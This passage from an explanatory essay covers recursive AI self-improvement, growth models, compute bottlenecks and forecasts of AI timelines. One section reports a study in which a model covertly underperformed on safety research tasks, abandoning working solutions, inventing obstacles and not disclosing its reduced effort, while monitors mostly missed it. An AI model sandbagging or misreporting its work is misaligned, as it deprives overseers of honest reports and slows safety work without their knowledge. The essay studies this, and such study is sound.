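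Work that passes an automatic check can also be less useful than it looks. METR's *Notes* describe a March study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed all its tests and would have rejected about half of it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that the time horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. The exact ratios are doubtful because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from another index. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

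### A model that held back on safety research

All these tests assume that an agent is trying its best. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra sometimes was not. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable and about 10 percent when it was safety research, and it did not tell anyone that it was doing less.

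The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research involves tasks that sound unpleasant, such as teaching a model to evade its monitors so that engineers can improve the monitors. OpenAI says openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Anthropic hopes that, with recursive self-improvement, more capable models will also be better at making their successors safe. If a gap like Astra's held across a whole company, safety work would proceed at about five eighths the rate of capability work, and the company might not know. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and it would be even harder to notice in open-ended research. When an agent reports that no solution exists, as one did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a reader can't easily tell whether the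 problem is impossible or the agent gave up early or held back on purpose.

The finding covers one model and a limited set of tasks, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. Other companies can detect this kind of underperformance by running the same matched comparison. But the comparison needs tasks that a grader can score, and much alignment research does not consist of such tasks.

### From proofs to open questions

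Defenders of faster timelines reply that these tests evaluated models that companies have already replaced. Some evidence supports them. Kirgis and colleagues supported their findings with a board-game test in which older models failed to learn from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten games in a test of this kind. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people randomly assigned Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to speed up a training program as much as people assigned Opus 4.6 did in eight hours.

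However, that task had a clear score, and newer models still fall short on work without one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from mathematics. In the autumn of 2026 AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and in November the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Finding it must have taken some of the creativity that the agents in the other tests lacked, so it is no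 longer plausible that AI can only recombine known tricks.

It may still matter that a proof is either right or wrong, and that a computer can often tell which with little computation. A system can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, even if it cannot predict which are promising. Epoch's task also had a score, but the models did badly at it, perhaps because each attempt used hours of processor time and the results varied by chance. This suggests that the speed, reliability and computing needs of a check matter, as well as whether the work can be checked at all. Cunningham and Shetty make a similar point about the main stage of training a large model, where finding out whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

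Success in mathematics should therefore carry over first to the parts of AI research with quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster. It is weaker evidence that AI can judge which questions to ask, since people had chosen the famous problems long before AI solved them. A frontier company might be able to train some of that judgement by having models predict the results of its past experiments, but its records only cover questions that its researchers thought were worth the compute.

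## Economic models of whether self-improvement accelerates (2025–2026)

The AI agents that researchers tested in 2026 could do only part of a researcher's job. Economists have mostly studied what would happen once AI can do the whole job, asking whether each improvement would then speed up or delay the next. Progress at a company with a fully automated laboratory could still slow year after year if good ideas became scarce faster than its AI researchers multiplied.

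### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technology in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of a company's algorithms, which doubles when the company can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Research raises *A* at the rate

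d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(1 − *b*) · *L*^*a*.

*L* is the amount of research labour, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent *a* measures how much extra labour helps. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

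growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*^(−*b*) · *L*^*a*.

With a fixed staff, every doubling of *A* divides its growth rate by 2^*b*. If *a* and *b* are both 1, a company has to double its staff each time *A* doubles to keep *A* growing at the same rate. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to grow steadily, and Chollet observed the same in science.

AI differs from farming because the research can produce its own researchers. If better algorithms halve the compute that one AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many. Once AI does nearly all the work, *L* therefore grows in step with *A*, and

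growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*a* − *b*).

Each doubling of *A* doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*a*, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^*b*. Progress accelerates only if *a* is greater than *b*.

If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, and ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take just under six years. If *b* is 1.25 instead, each later doubling takes about 19 percent more time than the one before, and ten take almost 25 years. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so knowing that they do isn't enough to determine which case applies to AI.

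Past growth gives a rough estimate of *a*/*b*. As long as *A* grows at a steady rate, the extra labour must be just making up for the extra difficulty, so *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments each roughly tripled every year. That makes *a*/*b* equal to 1, on the border between the two cases. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency rose tenfold a year, which would make the ratio about 2.1. Another estimate, for the first stage of training alone, is that efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, which would make it 0.8.

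Taken literally, the model also allows an impossible result. With *b* at 0.8, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into less than eight years. Ord argues that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time each round of the loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the example, the thirtieth doubling would take less than a week, which is less time than companies need to train a large model. The delay between rounds matters here, as it did in Yudkowsky's reactor. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, a possibility he thinks others have neglected.

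### Researchers without enough computers

The simple model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent.

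Labour can replace some compute, because a careful researcher can design a smaller experiment or drop a bad idea without testing it. But if ideas can only be tested at nearly full scale, extra researchers will mostly wait for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula. If *K* is the compute available for research and γ is its weight, the total research effort is

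*F* = (γ*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *K*^γ · *L*^(1 − γ). Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, compute stays fixed, and AI makes research labour 100 times as plentiful:

| σ | Rise in research effort from 100 times the labour | Most that unlimited labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30-fold | no limit |
| 1 | 10-fold | no limit |
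| 0.5 | just under 2-fold | 2-fold |

When σ is above 1, progress still accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*. When σ is exactly 1, only labour's share counts, so (1 − γ)*a* has to be greater than *b*. In the faster of the two examples above, (1 − γ)*a* is 0.5 with equal weights and *b* is 0.8, so progress would now slow down.

When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing, and progress can accelerate only if *b* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as *A* rises. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion without any AI.

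These conditions apply to a short period when AI can fully replace human researchers but nobody has had time to build more computers. In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill said the question was what happens after AI reaches that point, and that substantial self-improvement might well come earlier. So even a σ below 1 wouldn't rule out a large one-off gain.

### Two answers from the same four companies

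Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year, but only DeepMind's data cover the whole period. Compute became much cheaper over that time relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and researchers are good substitutes. On this reasoning, they estimate σ at 2.58, well above 1, so a shortage of compute would not by itself prevent an explosion.

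Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, counting experiments instead of raw compute. As a company's best models grow, experiments must grow too to show what would work in them. So they divided research compute by the compute used for training to get the number of near-full-scale experiments a company could run. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

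The answers differ because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If a calculation costs a tenth as much but training the best model takes 100 times as many calculations, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. In the first version, companies bought far more compute as its price fell, as they would if it could replace labour. In the second, they kept paying for full-scale experiments even though the price rose faster than wages, as they would if labour could not replace those experiments.

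Neither version is clearly right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely. The second depends heavily on how much compute each company used for research each year, which Whitfill and Wu did not know. They used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

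The ratio itself is doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The two figures are far apart, though they may rest on different definitions of research. An error of the same size every year would cancel out of the calculation, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would distort both estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, calls the pair's findings inconclusive.

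A low σ would matter less if AI learned to get more out of small experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that being able to predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, as long as that ability stays constant. But if each generation of AI predicted better than the last, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments. Predicting well depends partly on research judgement, so the compute bottleneck and the doubts about AI's judgement are related.

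Compute for training the final model may also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm would be of little use until a company had enough chips to take advantage of it. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because the supply of compute kept growing and they had little reason to look for others. An AI with a fixed supply of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

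### The nine economists' threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to get around the uncertainty over σ. They measure how much AI adds to research effort, whatever mixture of labour and compute produces it. Their loop has three links: research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour or compute. The condition is

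(return to research) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (AI capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They put the first term, the ratio *a*/*b*, at 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points. If doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much, the third term is 6.5. The second term then has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

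The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in 2026, which is about 9 percent per point over those 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That gives the loop about three fifths of the strength it needs, and probably less, because the fourfold figure is likely too high. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

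The 9 percent figure is an average, so the recent gain per point may be higher. If the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the last eight raised that to four times, the average would be the same, but each of the later points would have added about 15 percent. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency had been rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, each point would have to add only about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would exceed that. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

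OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more valuable to the company's researchers. But research effort may also be growing much faster than the threefold rate in the calculation. If algorithms haven't improved correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen.

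More capable AI also earns its maker more revenue, which pays for chips and data that help make AI more capable still. In the economists' fuller model, these financial loops add to the research loop, so if research supplies three fifths of the required strength, they would have to supply the other two fifths. Nobody has measured them well enough to know whether they do. They are also slower than the research loop because they require new data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

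World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* finds that AI can produce explosive growth even in an economy held back by tasks that only people can do, provided it takes over new tasks quickly enough. But if the feedback is only just strong enough for this, the explosion may take many decades to become noticeable.

An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others, and some parts have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a "growth spurt". It ends, as Amdahl's law would suggest, when the parts AI can't improve determine the pace.

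The economists also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that most jobs require, and the loop requires only the narrow ones. AI might therefore keep getting better at improving its own training, and at mathematics and software, where a computer can check the results, while improving much more slowly at messier work. The economists think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would be a turning point for AI research, but it would transform the rest of society only if the gains spread.

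### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical than the economists. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and accepts that narrow superintelligence already exists. He also admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

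Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the nine economists' model, but the economists' own rough figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. If the model's other numbers stay the same, Naam's range would require the 16 points to have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. That guess is plausible, because the fourfold figure probably overstates the gain considerably. METR's audit in November implied that AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, but the company had more capable models by then, so the gain per point could still be small.

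According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Naam expects diminishing returns, so each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating.

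The last point has held up worst, since METR found that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The argument from diminishing returns is stronger but incomplete. In the growth model, steady progress takes exponentially more research effort whenever *b* is above zero, as it is in both examples at the start. With *b* at 0.8, each doubling of *A* means a company needs about 1.7 times as much labour to keep up its pace, but it doubles the AI labour available. Naam would also have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers, or that the scarce resource is one AI can't supply, such as chips.

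Whether returns seem to diminish also depends on the scale used. On Epoch's index, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, whether from one million units to two million or from one billion to two billion, so a chart of points against compute flattens sharply. But a point does not represent a fixed amount of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the index, on which each doubling of compute multiplies a model's score by about 90, so the same models show steeply increasing returns.

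The nine economists' threshold avoids this problem because changing the scale strengthens one link in the loop and weakens another by the same factor. It is therefore better evidence than the shape of any single curve. But changing the scale cannot help if the index measures the wrong abilities, for instance because it contains too many tasks with clear answers.

The conclusion also depends on whether progress is measured against time or money. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated while each unit of progress had become more expensive. Charting ability by year would therefore support the believers, while charting it by dollars spent would support Naam. Garicano and Imas also estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but, like Naam's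 argument, doesn't rule it out.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable. In the growth model, this would mean that *a* is low. If doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, *a* is about 0.5, and progress accelerates only if *b* is lower than that. Cunningham and colleagues describe some evidence for this view, a test in which METR paid for more and more agent time to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed.

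The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes for the opposing view, expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He thinks both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields, and that their results are similarly easy to check. If Patel is right, the 9 percent average is a poor guide to the next few points, because AI's contribution could jump once it matched the best human researchers. But ideas about training frontier models can take far more compute to check than proofs do, so the comparison with mathematics works best if σ is high, which Whitfill and Wu's data can't establish.

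## Forecasts of when AI will do the work of AI researchers

Growth models describe what might happen once AI takes over AI research, but not when that will happen. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated about a 60 percent chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028. That spring, the median expert on a large forecasting panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050.

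Both forecasts could be right, because they predict different events. An AI system that does all the research at an AI company might still be worse than a good professional at editing a film or settling a pay dispute. Forecasters mostly predict the date of one of three events: AI doing AI research without people, AI matching the best experts in every field, or AI being able to do nearly all work.

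### What the panel's 2050 refers to

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming that it happens. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must

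- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and
- cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree on this before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

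These dates would be later without the condition. Someone who gave the median answer to every question would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) and wouldn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

The definition is also demanding. It excludes a system that beats professionals in every occupation but one, and a system that a company keeps for itself, as many of the researchers Field interviewed expected companies to do. The panel expects much faster progress in software alone. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028.

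### Earlier dates for other events

Clark's event is much narrower, because his model wouldn't have to be on sale, cheap or good at any other job. He gave it a 30 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, and went no higher because AI research seemed to need some creativity that AI had not yet shown in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will take that as a sign of a fundamental deficiency in today's technology.

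The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an even earlier date. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. That is a lower bar than the term suggests, because such a company might still do better with both.

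In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel's second event is close to what the panel calls AGI, so here they really disagree, by about twenty years. He thinks automated research will produce so much progress in a single year that AI will soon catch up in every other field. Anyone who expects AGI in 2050 must doubt either that AI research will be automated soon or that AI will catch up in other fields so quickly afterwards.

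Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback loop will be fast. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil discusses a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that happens without extra chips or data and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. Both think even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Even so, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years earlier than the expert panel's.

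The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, if nothing slows AI down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of this view.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An all-AI research staff beats the best all-human one | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
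| Clark | A frontier model can train its successor without people | About 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, on Patel's podcast | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI on sale beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
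| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of US adults many of the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. One such discovery is a much lower bar than the panel's AGI, so a person could expect it by 2030 and still agree with the panel about 2050.

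More than half of the Anthropic staff surveyed, but only 5 percent of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030. For an Anthropic researcher, this is close to a forecast of automated AI research. But the 1,334 staff who answered came from every department, according to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), so the figure is not for researchers alone.

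The two groups largely agree about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their work also expect higher unemployment. But the groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. Experience and self-selection could both explain this disagreement, as with the company researchers Field interviewed.

The figures probably make the gap look a little more precise than it is. Between 12 and 21 percent of the members of the public surveyed answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". The polling company repeated the survey with other US adults in September, before the most famous of the autumn's mathematical results, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44 percent.

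### Two older forecasts

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them about the argument, much like Good's, that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Just over half of those asked gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

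Nobody can check that answer until AI does nearly all research and development. The doubling that METR estimates at Anthropic is much smaller than a tenfold rise, and it concerns AI models, whereas the question was about technology in general.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. Its many numerical predictions make it easier to check. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. At that pace, the rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

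By August the group had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several of the scenario's misses. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026 and that the leading American company would secure itself against top criminal hackers, but neither seems to have happened. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be to the public. The scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was much more accurate.

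In November the same group concluded that AI was speeding up AI research more than the scenario had predicted, which put this measure five months ahead of schedule. This is compatible with the August grade, which averaged many measures. The new figure covers one measure at one company, Anthropic, and depends on METR's guess about how much of the company's extra speed comes from AI.

The scenario has held up well for such a detailed story, though the people who assessed its accuracy also wrote it and had an interest in a favorable result. Its dramatic events are set in 2027, so being roughly right about coding agents in 2026 is only modest evidence that superintelligence will follow a year later.

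### What makes forecasters change their minds

Many forecasts start from the time horizon. The simplest method assumes that it keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the length that the job requires:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required time horizon ÷ present time horizon).

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) changed two of these inputs. Its forecast is for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four and cut the required time horizon, at 80 percent reliability, from three years of work to one.

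In a simple calculation, these changes shorten the forecast by two years. At the time, the best models had an 80 percent time horizon of about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that horizon must double about 12 times under the old inputs, which takes 5.5 years, and 10.4 times under the new ones, which takes 3.5 years. Kokotajlo's actual model is more complicated, and his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

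The new doubling time is based on data, but the new requirement reflects how impressive Kokotajlo found Claude Opus 4.6. No one has measured how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, and the group says that there may be no finite length that is enough. Its forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up.

For these reasons, the group now prefers to extrapolate *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, assuming that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put *u* at 2 in August, with a doubling every five months, and thought that an automated coder would need a *u* of about 20. So *u* − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Raising the required *u* to 32 would add less than four months. The forecast is therefore less sensitive to this requirement, its most doubtful input, but the starting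 value and growth rate come partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind more than any trend line did. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 paper, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Patel, AI solved one of these problems in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026. The forecast is consistent with success in 2026, but few people who gave that answer can have thought it likely so soon.

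Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a proof without new ideas may disappoint them, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that works. He adds that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because the main ideas were already available. A tireless system that had read everything might have combined them sooner, though the right ideas are much easier to pick out in hindsight.

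Beliefs about bottlenecks explain much of the remaining disagreement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. He points to existing measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are good ways to recognise a better model, though testing one can still be expensive.

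Data may be another bottleneck, and Eli Lifland pushes his forecast later partly because of it. A study Patel paid for found that better data explained more of the improvement in the main stage of training between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this without being experts in other fields, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too. But teaching a model the unwritten skills of a surgeon or a diplomat may require data that nobody can get by filtering existing text.

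### Who answers, and how they read the question

A survey's median forecast can change because different people answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) avoids this problem by following individual forecasters. In 2025, nearly all the forecasters who changed their dates moved them later, but from January to April 2026 they all moved them earlier. Most were probably reacting to the same news and to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

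The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the 2025 and 2026 answers of 264 experts and superforecasters. Their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose slightly, and 74 percent stayed close to their earlier answer. Their views changed far less than Patel's did, but they answered before the autumn's mathematics results and METR's audit of Anthropic.

Volunteers differ from invited panelists. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people who entered a forecasting contest, mostly after seeing it on X or in an AI newsletter. They tended to be early in their careers, to expect powerful AI fairly soon and to see a high risk of catastrophe. Their median forecast is weak evidence of what experts in general believe, though they may still forecast well.

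The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of respondents. AI Impacts asked one group of researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked another group the same about every *occupation*. The first group's combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, and the second group's gave the same chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers ought to be similar. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a nurse or a judge, and they find it hard to imagine a machine replacing either. Differences in wording may also explain some of the apparent disagreement between surveys.

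The institute's panel has had similar problems. An earlier question asked what percentage of panelists would agree, at the end of 2030, that a given scenario best matched AI's progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many respondents probably gave their own probability for the scenario instead. Someone who gives a scenario a 30 percent chance should not expect 30 percent of the panel to choose it, because nearly all panelists may choose it if it happens. The institute changed how it described the results but maintained that its main findings held. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario offered came close to AGI, which could make rapid progress seem like the normal expectation.

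For the 2026 AGI question, panelists also had to predict what the panel would agree on, so their dates may mix expectations about AI with expectations about other panelists. A footnote in the institute's article describes the event differently, as AI surpassing "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter than the main definition in one way and looser in another.

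Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred, while the panel's forecast for mathematics now looks too slow. The panel's median expert also expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. These errors are a reason to give wide ranges, not to move every date earlier.

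### What faster research would bring

People who agree on the date might still disagree about what would follow. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

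METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger computers with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The median expert gave the tripling a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. The medians were much closer when the two groups were asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, at 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters.

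The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the effects. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster as deadly as COVID and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 percent for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. When METR told them to assume that progress had tripled or risen tenfold, both groups raised their estimates, but the gap did not close.

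The participants' reasons are more useful than their exact figures, which mean little because there were only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes in any case.

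Some experts on the larger panel apparently expect AI to change civilisation even without AGI, while people are still better than it at some office jobs. On average, the panel gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at least as important as agriculture by 2040, but the median expert's answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by then. The comparison is inexact because one figure is an average and the other is a median.

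## The dispute over benefits and how soon they would arrive

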